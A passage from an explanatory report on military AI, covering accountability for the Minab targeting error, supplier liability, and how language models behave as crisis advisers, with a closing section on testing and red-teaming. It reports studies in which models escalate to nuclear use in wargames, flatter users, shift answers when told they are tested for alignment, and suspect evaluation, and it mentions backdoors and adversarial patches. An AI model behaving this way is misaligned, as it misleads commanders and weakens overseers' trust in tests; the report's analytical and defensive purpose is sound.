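An officer can learn which databases feed the software, whether it checks the age of an entry, and when a person last confirmed what a building is for. The law doesn't require commanders to inspect a model's weights, which none of them can do. A staff that believes Maven flags stale data could test this in an afternoon, rather than rely on the supplier's briefings, by adding ten old records for fictitious sites to a training copy of the system and counting the warnings that appear.

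After such a test, an officer could hardly claim to have trusted the software in good faith. This gives commanders a reason to avoid testing, since they may find it easier to plead ignorance if they never test. Armed forces can remove that incentive by making the test a duty, so that failing to do one counts against the commander.

The officers who launch the missiles are in a weaker position, because a ship's crew normally receives a Tomahawk's target from a headquarters and cannot see the building. If the coordinates are accurate and the order appears lawful, the captain has little reason to object. Refusing out of unease alone would rarely be right, and could endanger other forces whose plans depend on the strike.

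With little effort, headquarters could include in every strike order the date when someone last verified the target's use. The order for Minab might then have shown a date many years in the past, and the captain could have asked for a check before launching. Most checks would find that the target was still valid, and the delay would be a nuisance. But an hour's delay is usually acceptable when the target is a building that has been there for decades.

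### The supplier's position

American courts have already considered whether the makers of a naval combat system must pay for a mistake in its use. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims. It held that Congress had protected the government from lawsuits over wartime combat activities, and that letting the families sue the manufacturers would defeat the purpose of that protection.

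Families of the American sailors killed in the attack on *Stark* also failed when they sued the makers of the ship's Phalanx gun, alleging that it was defective. In *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992), another appeals court dismissed the case because a trial would have exposed military secrets. A suit against Palantir over Minab would face both obstacles, so the company is unlikely to be held liable in American courts even if its software contributed to the error.

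A third rule protects suppliers whose products follow the government's instructions. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition is the most relevant to Maven. A company that knew users wrongly expected a warning about old data would have a weaker defence if it had not told them the software did no such check. No public evidence shows what Palantir knew about those expectations.

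Palantir's argument about the data is strong but incomplete. The DIA maintains the target database, and a supplier cannot inspect every building in Iran, but Palantir designs what appears on the screen. It can show the date of an entry in large type, hide it behind two clicks or leave it out. It can also stop the software from recommending a site that nobody has verified for five years. Palantir is at least partly morally responsible for these choices, even where the law gives the victims no remedy.

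The Pentagon shares that responsibility because it decides what to buy and what to accept. Lawsuits put little pressure on suppliers, so most of the pressure has to come from contracts. A navy could require the software to display the age of every record, pay for independent tests of that feature, and withhold payment if the software fails them. These terms would avoid the quarrel the Pentagon had with Anthropic because they would leave the commander in control of lawful operations.

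Victims sometimes receive money without a court judgment. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, as part of a settlement with Iran. The UN mission has called for full compensation for the victims at Minab.

### The records an inquiry needs

The *Vincennes* had recorded its own data, so investigators could show that the crew was wrong about the airliner's altitude. An inquiry into AI-assisted targeting needs equally good records of what people saw as well as what the software calculated.

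| Record | What it would show about Minab |
|---|---|
| Every change to the target's database entry | Who reviewed the building, and when |
| Log of who opened the analyst's 2019 note | Whether any planner had seen the correction |
| Images and dates on each reviewer's screen | Whether the reviewer could tell that the data was old |
| The request to Maven, its reply and the software version | Whether Maven only returned the entry or also raised its priority |
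| Vetting requests, warnings and the reasons for overriding them | Whether someone forgot a check or decided to skip it |
| Time between opening and approving the target | How much review the approval involved |

An ordinary log might record that an officer approved a target at 3.12am, but not that another window hid the date of the image. Saving a copy of the screen at the moment of approval would solve that problem. It would also protect an officer who had no way of seeing the error, because the log alone would show only that the officer made a bad decision.

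Investigators may also need to repeat the original request to find out why the software recommended a site. This requires the software, the model and the database as they were on 28 February. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude in Maven by early October, and someone may since have corrected the school's entry in the database. Unless the military preserved copies of the original model and database, nobody will be able to repeat the request under the same conditions.

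## Can language models advise commanders in a crisis?

Officers already ask language models questions such as how Iran will respond to a tighter blockade, partly because the same software is fast and often useful for the reading and writing that fill a staff's day. A commander cannot look up the answer to such a question, as someone could have looked up the school in Minab, and may never find out whether the advice was good.

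### What staffs use the models for

In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". He was using ChatGPT to help with decisions about leadership and readiness. He was talking mainly about running his organisation, not about giving orders in combat.

Language models have more formal uses at nearly every step of military planning, according to *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), a US Air Force officer's study for Air University. A model can summarise orders from a higher headquarters, propose courses of action, play the enemy while the staff tests them, draft the annexes of an order and flag tasks that fall behind schedule. Perry describes all of these uses as in development or already in practice. The National Security Institute reports in *Playing the Adversary* (2026) that it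 ran an AI-enabled wargame with NATO defence attachés in November 2025. The report examines whether AI can play a realistic adversary.

The best evidence that software can match a staff comes from narrow planning problems. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, AI produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human planners took about 16 minutes to produce three. The general who described the result said not all of the AI's plans were viable. The Air Force reported that in a later trial, 97% of the options from the best-performing software were viable, compared with 48% of those from human planners, who took about 19 minutes.

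That comparison slightly favours the software, because it compares the best of several products with people in general. The tools were also built for the job, so the result is weak evidence about general chatbots. But the software has a real advantage on a problem that a fleet headquarters faces every day, and an officer can check its answer, for example by using a chart to see whether a plan sends an aircraft beyond its fuel range.

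### Where the advice goes wrong

The false report about the Chinese ship began with a chatbot's wrong conclusion about the cargo. Models write such mistakes as fluently as they write correct answers. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial models, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on difficult factual questions. The model got 53% right. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time and otherwise declined to answer. At those rates, an officer who asked 100 such questions would get 53 correct answers, about 41 wrong ones and no answer to the other six.

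Access to good documents reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as the analyst with the ship's manifest found. A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the current situation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Similarly, a staff asking about the Strait of Hormuz could get an account of the 1980s tanker war with the names changed.

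Asking a language model the same question twice can produce different advice. The model gives every possible next word fragment a probability, and the software then picks one partly at random. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by giving eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Half of the scenarios were about escalation in a crisis, and in those the model chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers asked every question five times, in a new order each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

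All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The models are less erratic than the 43% figure makes them seem. If a model gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every question, five answers in a row would match about 44% of the time, since 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44. An officer who asked once would then get a different answer about one time in seven. In practice, some questions always got the same answer while others split almost evenly, and an officer can't tell from the screen which kind of question they have asked. Reducing the randomness would make the answers more consistent, but not better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

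Small changes in wording can affect a model's answers more than chance does. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt began with one extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". Without that sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12.

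No staff would type that sentence, but every headquarters that installs a model writes standing instructions for it. A line in those instructions about supporting the commander's intent might also affect the model's advice. The only way to find out is to test the model with and without that line.

The language used can change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival without any risk of retaliation. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the English prompt also told the model to do all its reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93%. When it told the model to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

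Each figure comes from 30 runs of a game in which launching guaranteed a win, with a prompt that never mentioned civilians. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run. The rates are therefore weak evidence of what these models would recommend in a real crisis, but the gap between languages should worry an alliance, because an American fleet staff and its Japanese partners could ask the same model the same question and get different advice.

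Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Generals are more exposed to this than most users because the people around them already have reasons to agree with them. A request such as "Confirm that the northern route is safer" is a poor way to test a plan because it invites agreement from subordinates and chatbots alike.

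### Models in command

The most alarming evidence comes from experiments in which models play national leaders. In a 2024 experiment that Fujimoto and Benz cite, Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. All five escalated early on, and nuclear strikes occurred, though rarely. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly resembled the experts but could be more aggressive, and their answers changed with details of the scenario. These models are now several generations old.

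*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, is the best-known recent test of language models in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

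In each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the number Payne had given each one. Announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" scored 125, a single tactical strike 450, and full strategic war 1,000.

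| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or more | Games in which it reached 850 or more | Games in which it reached 1,000 | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached 450 in 95% of the games. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, starting with a symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest move any model made was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

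Nuclear moves seldom made the other side back down. Opponents reduced their level of force after 25% of all nuclear-level moves, including threats, and after 18% of those rated 450 or above. *Shall we play a game*, Payne's own essay about the study for King's College London, gives the 25% figure for tactical nuclear use, which slightly overstates how persuasive the weapons were.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. It reached 450 in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, just after its opponent, Gemini, had predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold.

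### How much of this comes from the game

The 95% figure needs correcting. Payne labels everything from 450 upwards "tactical use", but the options at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, not attacks. On three occasions a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games that went no further, nuclear use occurred in 17 of the 21 games, not 20, which is still a large majority.

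Full strategic war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through random accidents, which Payne had included in the study and which could push a nuclear-level move up by one to three steps. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the study, highlights this result in its title. GPT-5.2 had chosen extremely dangerous actions in both cases, so the accident rule only partly excuses it.

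The scoring matters more, because a side that made a concession would almost always lose ground. Each turn, the side that had chosen the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, so the first use also increased the value of later threats. Refusing to concede is fairly sensible under these rules. A frightened person might still have conceded, since losing a game is better than losing a city, and it is odd that more than 600 moves did not include even one symbolic gesture.

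Payne's scenarios also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that "backing down or appearing weak" would cost the country its allies. In the scenario where Gemini chose strategic war, both players read that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, which makes it less surprising that Gemini called unpredictability a useful tool while playing that leader. Payne replies that the models took turns on both sides and kept their distinctive styles. That is a good answer to the claim that the roles explain the differences between models, but it does not explain why they all escalated.

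The closest thing to a replication also suggests that the game's design affects escalation. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their AI players to escalate and were surprised when they didn't. The game involved two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute, and the players set their own goals. The first version ended peacefully after some nuclear demonstrations, and the second ended peacefully even though one side had gained new tactical weapons. In the third, the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

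League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so the missing objective may not be the whole explanation. League and Dawson acknowledge this and propose a few hundred runs to separate the effect of the missing objective from that of free-form moves.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) supports them with a much simpler game. In each round, models chose between attacking and doing nothing, and a side did best if it attacked alone. War broke out in 65% of 80 games. The figure fell to 42.5% when the models could exchange messages, and rose to 100% when they were told that the game had exactly ten rounds. The other versions also stopped after ten rounds, but the models didn't know that they would. In textbook game theory, attacking is the best strategy in a game like this with a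 known end, so the models were arguably playing well.

GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the test by Jensen and colleagues, so the two are easy to compare. In the test, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation. In Payne's games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in all eight it played. A long game gives a model more chances to escalate, but not enough to explain the difference. Those games lasted 11 turns on average, and a 2% chance per turn would produce at least one nuclear strike in about 20% of games of that length.

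Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the cause lies in the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Their private doubts rarely appear online. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and it is hard to reconcile with the peaceful games at Livermore, whose players had presumably learned from much the same books.

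Human players also escalate in wargames. Proud Prophet, an American wargame in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked its players and helped turn US policy away from controlled escalation, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players in the same scenarios, so their results cannot show that models are more dangerous than human commanders. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models are evidence about models and tell us very little about how people would fight. This is a serious objection to using such games to predict a war, but officers can still use them to learn how the software behaves.

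The three models Payne tested have successors, which might behave better or worse. Newer models are still sensitive to wording, since all 20 in Chupilkin's September study shifted in the same direction when the wording changed.

### Asking for advice without asking for a decision

A headquarters would supply, without thinking about it, the kinds of objectives and deadlines that led to escalation in the games. A commander's staff nearly always gives its software an objective, and a crisis nearly always has a deadline, so the escalation cannot be dismissed as an artefact of the games.

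Suppose four Iranian gunboats are escorting a tanker towards the American blockade line and will reach it in two hours. A tired staff officer might type, "How do we stop this tanker before 1400 without looking weak?" Like Payne's scenarios, this request contains an objective, a deadline and a warning against backing down. A better request would ask for five options, including letting the tanker through, with the likely downsides of each and the facts each depends on. The model can then help without being told which answer the staff wants.

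The officer should also ask several times, in different words, and once from the Iranian commander's point of view. Where the answers differ, the staff still has to settle the matter for itself. Agreement is only mildly reassuring because all the answers could share the same bias. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times on a scale with the butcher's thumb on it.

The choice of options offered to a model also needs care. When Jensen and colleagues reran some of their questions and allowed the models to reject every listed option, the models did so in 19% of the escalation answers. They mostly combined the options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 alternatives they proposed across all subjects included a nuclear element. A staff that offers a model five bold options may get a bolder answer than if it had asked an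 open question.

The models' analysis was often better than their choices. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 identified that opponents were exploiting its restraint but did not change its approach. Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and, in the same turn, threatened to destroy cities. An officer who wants only advice can use that warning and ignore the threat, but a model allowed to decide would issue the threat.

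Officers have less reason to rely on the models' forecasts of the enemy. Payne counts a forecast as roughly right if it came within 50 points of the opponent's move, and 51% to 66% of forecasts met that test, depending on the model. The test is generous, because everything from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war fits between 3 and 100. Between 6% and 11% of forecasts underestimated the opponent's move by at least 200 points, an error large enough that a commander could expect a conventional attack and receive a nuclear one.

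Language models are probably most useful in a headquarters for challenging plans. Perry suggests using the model as a devil's advocate, because staffs drift into agreement and junior officers hesitate to contradict senior ones, while a chatbot has no career to protect. Because chatbots also tend to agree with their users, the staff should tell the model that the plan failed and ask why, instead of asking whether it is good.

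When a language model is used to raise objections to a plan, its mistakes do little harm if the staff has time to check them. Suppose it raises twelve objections, nine of them worthless, and each takes three minutes to check. The staff finds three real problems in 36 minutes, which is time well spent a week before an operation. A destroyer's crew with an unknown aircraft eight minutes away could not check even three of the objections. Planners still have to guard against automation bias when the model raises no objection, because they may take that as evidence that the plan is sound.

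Panda and Reddie recommend a similar role in wargames with human players, where models could write scenarios, prepare answers to questions the players might ask and sort hundreds of pages of notes afterwards. They argue from experience and give no measurements, but a model's mistake in an exercise does little harm.

### Grading a model like a lieutenant

To help commanders choose a model, Perry proposes judging models much as officers judge a new lieutenant, by character, competence and control. Character covers ethics, fairness and safety. Competence covers truthfulness, robustness and privacy. Control covers transparency and accountability, including whether a commander can understand, audit and override the model's output. Perry takes scores from TrustLLM, a set of academic tests, and combines them into a weighted total for each model. Perry concludes that no model is perfect, but some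 are better suited to military work than others.

The headings are useful because officers already think in these terms, but the total score depends on weights that are Perry's own proposal, which makes it less useful. Suppose one model scores 90 for character, 60 for competence and 70 for control, and another scores 65, 85 and 70. With equal weights they tie at 73.3. If character counts for 50%, competence for 30% and control for 20%, the first model wins by 77 to 72. If the weights for character and competence are swapped, the second wins by 76 to 71. Reasonable officers could defend either set of weights, so a ranking is worth little unless it stays the same under different reasonable weights.

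Some of the scores may also measure the wrong thing. A model can score well on a civilian safety test by refusing to discuss weapons, but that would make it useless to a staff planning an air defence. Perry recognises this difficulty and presents the cases both for and against safety and privacy. Control, the part of the triad that matters most when the advice is bad, has the weakest numbers behind it. Perry acknowledges that good measures of transparency and accountability are missing and calls for new ones.

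The study's scores are also out of date. Air University accepted the study in May 2025 and published it in March 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the ones Perry compared. The framework may still be useful, but a staff would have to run the tests again on the model it has.

A navy would not put a lieutenant of excellent character in charge of the bridge if he could not navigate. It could judge models the same way, setting a minimum score for each task instead of adding up the scores. For summarising intelligence, it might reject any model that invents a source more than once in a thousand summaries. For proposing courses of action in a crisis, it might require the model to include at least one concession, an option that none of the three models in Payne's study ever chose.

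## What testing can show before a system is fielded

Checking a requirement such as "no more than one invented source in a thousand summaries" takes a great deal of work. To be reasonably sure that a model meets it, a navy would need to check about 3,000 summaries and find no invented sources. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that labels ships.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and no trial affects another. Its chance of passing all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty:

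$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The second line holds because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, a navy can be fairly confident that the system fails less than about 1% of the time. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials. One failure in the 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

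A failure rate of 1% is high for a busy headquarters, where 5,000 contacts a day would mean 50 wrong labels. A clean test record can also be luck. A system that fails on average once in 200 trials has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If five suppliers each entered a system with that failure rate in the same test, there would be a 72% chance that at least one got a perfect score, and the navy would probably buy one that did.

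### What war does to the numbers

Three hundred trials often provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials would. Suppose a test team films ten boats from 30 angles each. If the classifier's success depends almost entirely on the boat, the team has effectively run ten trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%.

The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Suppose a classifier gets a perfect score in tests that leave out smoke and damaged cameras. If one wartime contact in ten appears through smoke or a damaged camera, and the classifier gets half of those wrong, it would misclassify at least 5% of all contacts in war.

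The cases that trials miss are much more dangerous when an enemy is looking for them. Suppose a classifier misreads one paint scheme in 10,000. A test of 300 random schemes has about a 3% chance of including one that fools it. An enemy with a copy of the model can try 30,000 schemes on a computer, with a 95% chance of finding one. If the enemy then paints every boat that way, the classifier might fail against all of them, even though the navy correctly estimated the error rate for the schemes it sampled. A backdoor is an extreme case, because only the person who planted it knows which trial would reveal it.

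The Pentagon traditionally rates new technology on a nine-level readiness scale. At level 7, a prototype has worked in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a model can reach that level and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would also judge a system on whether it pursues the commander's goals, whether the test evidence justifies confidence in it, how good its data is, who oversees it, and whether its operators are ready. They accept that a model may need thousands of simulated sorties, which slows deployment, but think the consequences of failure in combat justify the delay.

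Simulation makes thousands of trials practical. But those trials are good evidence of how a system will perform at sea only if the simulation includes whatever causes failures there. A programmer ashore could easily forget the salt and water droplets that affected the camera in the *Bauza* trials.

Recent frontier models often suspect they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

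### What the rules require

The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing "against adaptive adversaries", including repeated cyber tests. Its definition of failure includes errors that an enemy causes through spoofing, decoys or infiltration of the supply chain. Changes made after the first operational tests must be tested to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. The directive sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum failure rate, so either 300 or 30,000 trials could count as "rigorous" testing.

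Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Software that picks out or ranks targets inside a weapon system does not need this approval if an operator still selects the target, but it does need testing. Supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, a category that appears to include Phalanx, are likewise exempt from the approval but not from testing. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approval in urgent cases, but the waiver clause does not cover the tests.

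The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it excludes the chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship and probably most of the software in a maritime operations centre. It is less clear whether it covers Maven. CSIS argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and missiles, and wants it to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Even that change might not cover a tool that recommends a building as a target and waits for an officer's approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions instead.

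The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) set an early September deadline for revising the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The Pentagon had apparently published no new version by early December, so the 2023 text was still the public rule. The memorandum also ordered a plan for an AI test range if Congress provides the money, and standard methods for testing AI across the national security agencies by early October. Some of these methods may stay classified. The range and the methods could eventually help with testing software that the directive doesn't cover. But the memorandum also tells agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay", which leaves less time to test them with the new methods.

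Congress may put some of this into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into statute, set criteria for testing, and create a central record of failures and near misses. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon would also have to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. The House version left more to the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, which is not binding until it becomes law.

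Britain's main rule is Joint Service Publication 936, the current version of which dates from November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including planning assistants as well as weapons. The Cove summarises the publication's standard as "appropriate human oversight". NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. The principles call for clear human responsibility and for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. They set no pass mark and largely leave the testing to member states.

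### A smaller test office

The American armed services run their own tests, but the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, approves the operational test plans for major programmes and judges the results independently. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, arguing that redundant functions were slowing the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

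GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, reports that the testing office had 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Its naval branch fell from 15 posts to six, then rose to eight. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), cites the same audit for a higher starting figure of 126. The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though the auditors found several reasons for this besides the cuts.

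The office's loss of expertise may matter more than its loss of staff. The letter quotes the auditors' finding that staff took on programmes in unfamiliar areas of warfare. Staff also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster acquisition track. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the auditors' main concern that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

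A documented fault is much less dangerous than an undocumented one, because a crew can work around a fault it knows about. According to the letter, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. The concerns about the stability of Aegis software came from one of those reports. The Senate's draft bill would give the office more AI to check, while the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, as Liang notes.

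### Red teaming from GARD to SABER

Red teams look for failures deliberately, so they can find cases that random trials would almost certainly miss. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. Its researchers studied why models are easy to fool, built defences and developed common ways to test them. Their tools included Armory, software for running attacks against a model and measuring the damage, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. These shared tools let researchers test a defence against attacks that its inventors had not chosen.

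Many early defences worked only because they disrupted the attacker's calculation of how to change each pixel. Adding random noise or rounding off the pixel values makes that calculation useless, so the known attack fails, but images that fool the model still exist. An attacker who understands the defence can do the calculation on a smoother approximation of the model and use the result on the real one. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

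Some methods avoid this problem by proving mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter the model's output for a given image. But an enemy can make larger changes, which the proof does not cover. For example, a fibreglass cabin that makes an attack boat look like a pleasure craft changes thousands of pixels by a large amount.

GARD's successor concentrates on complete military systems. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* explains that researchers have usually tested poisoning and patches in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield. It concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian told DARPA that nobody had a well-developed way to check systems already in service, and that an enemy might combine several kinds of attack.

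SABER is meant to build an example red team and a method that operational testers can reuse. DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists two test systems, an off-road vehicle with cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team can include hacking specialists and people who make physical objects to fool sensors. It has to consider several sensors at once, which makes the test harder and more realistic because combining sensor data can expose an attack on one sensor. The team also receives different amounts of information about the target, which should help to separate attacks that a militia could attempt with a printer from those that need a stolen copy of the model.

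Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026. DARPA had apparently published no results by early December. The two test systems operate on land and in the air, so even good results would not answer a navy's questions about radar, AIS and salt water.

The 2023 framework from Walter and colleagues is closer to what a ship needs. In it, a red team agrees on limits with the system's owner, gathers intelligence on the system, attacks it, and ranks the attacks by how easy they are, what the attacker gains and how much harm they do. To test attacks on the collision-avoidance software safely, the team ran a mock-up of it on a smaller boat called *Yellow Tin*, a cheap solution that other navies could copy. The framework also includes retesting after repairs and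 at regular intervals, because new attacks keep appearing.

An enemy may still be able to break a system that a red team could not. The rule of three cannot be used to estimate that risk, because the team's attempts are not a random sample of what an enemy might try. The test report should therefore record how many people worked on the attack, for how long and with what access. A commander can learn much more from "Four specialists with a copy of the model found nothing in three weeks" than from "passed".

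### Testing after each update

An update changes a model's weights, and the new weights may fail on different cases. Suppose a navy wants to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If its testers can run and check 100 trials a day, they need 30 days without a single failure. The Pentagon wants vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of release, so even a test with no failures would finish on the day of the deadline. If suppliers released a new model every month, each test result would be out of date as soon as the test ended.

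After an update, a computer can rerun the model on 30,000 stored images overnight and flag every label that has changed. This catches errors on images the model used to label correctly, but not failures on kinds of boat missing from the collection. The score also becomes less meaningful if developers keep correcting the model until it passes the same images. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some images secret from developers and regularly adding new ones.

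Some updates can't wait for a month of trials. A crew under attack might reasonably accept a lightly tested update to their ship's Aegis models if the old ones keep missing a new kind of drone. They should at least know that the models have changed. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure no supplier can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval, but it does not require anyone to tell the watch officer.

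### What naval aviation and reactors can teach

CSET proposes rules for the people who use decision-support systems as well as for the software. Navies already apply similar rules to other dangerous equipment.

| CSET's proposal | Naval aviation | Naval reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Operators pass examinations, especially for lethal operations | Aircrew take regular written and flight checks on their type of aircraft | Operators pass written and oral examinations before standing watch alone |
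| Units certify repeatedly | Squadrons requalify before they deploy | An outside board comes aboard to examine the crew and its drills |
| A responsible-AI officer in each unit | Each squadron has an aviation safety officer | The officer in charge of the plant answers for its safe operation |
| Units record incidents and harms | Squadrons report hazards as well as accidents | Ships report even small problems to a central authority |

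Naval aviation shows how much standard procedures, regular checks and systematic reporting can achieve. The US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in 1954. They introduced these practices over the following decades, and the accident rate fell by more than 90%. Better aircraft and angled flight decks also contributed, so the improvement is evidence for the whole effort rather than for any one rule.

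AI failures are harder to count than aircraft crashes because a crew may never learn that the software mislabelled a fishing boat. An incident record will miss many errors unless someone regularly compares a sample of the labels with what the vessels turned out to be. The record also depends on people reporting their own mistakes. American naval aviation encourages this by separating safety investigations from disciplinary ones and by promising witnesses confidentiality in the most serious cases. An analyst would need a similar promise to report having sent a chatbot's fabricated information up the chain of command.

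Shared records would also make the statistics much more useful. One ship that checks 300 labels and finds no errors can put the failure rate below about 1%. If thirty ships get the same result and pool their records, they have 9,000 labels without an error and can put the rate below about 0.03%. This only works if all of them run the same version of the software in comparable conditions, which is another reason not to update it constantly.

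The comparison with reactors is weaker. A reactor changes slowly, and a single organisation controls its design, operator training and operating rules. An AI model may come from a company that replaces it several times a year, so operators should complete at least a short requalification when its pattern of errors changes. Unlike most reactor operators, military operators may also face an enemy who studies their instruments to find a false reading they will believe, so a unit's certification should test how they handle deception.

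CSET's responsible-AI officer could easily become an extra title for a busy lieutenant. An aviation safety officer has direct access to the commanding officer, and the AI officer would need the same access and enough time to read the incident reports. Britain already requires its main defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, but these officers work at a level far above a single ship.

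### Fielding in stages

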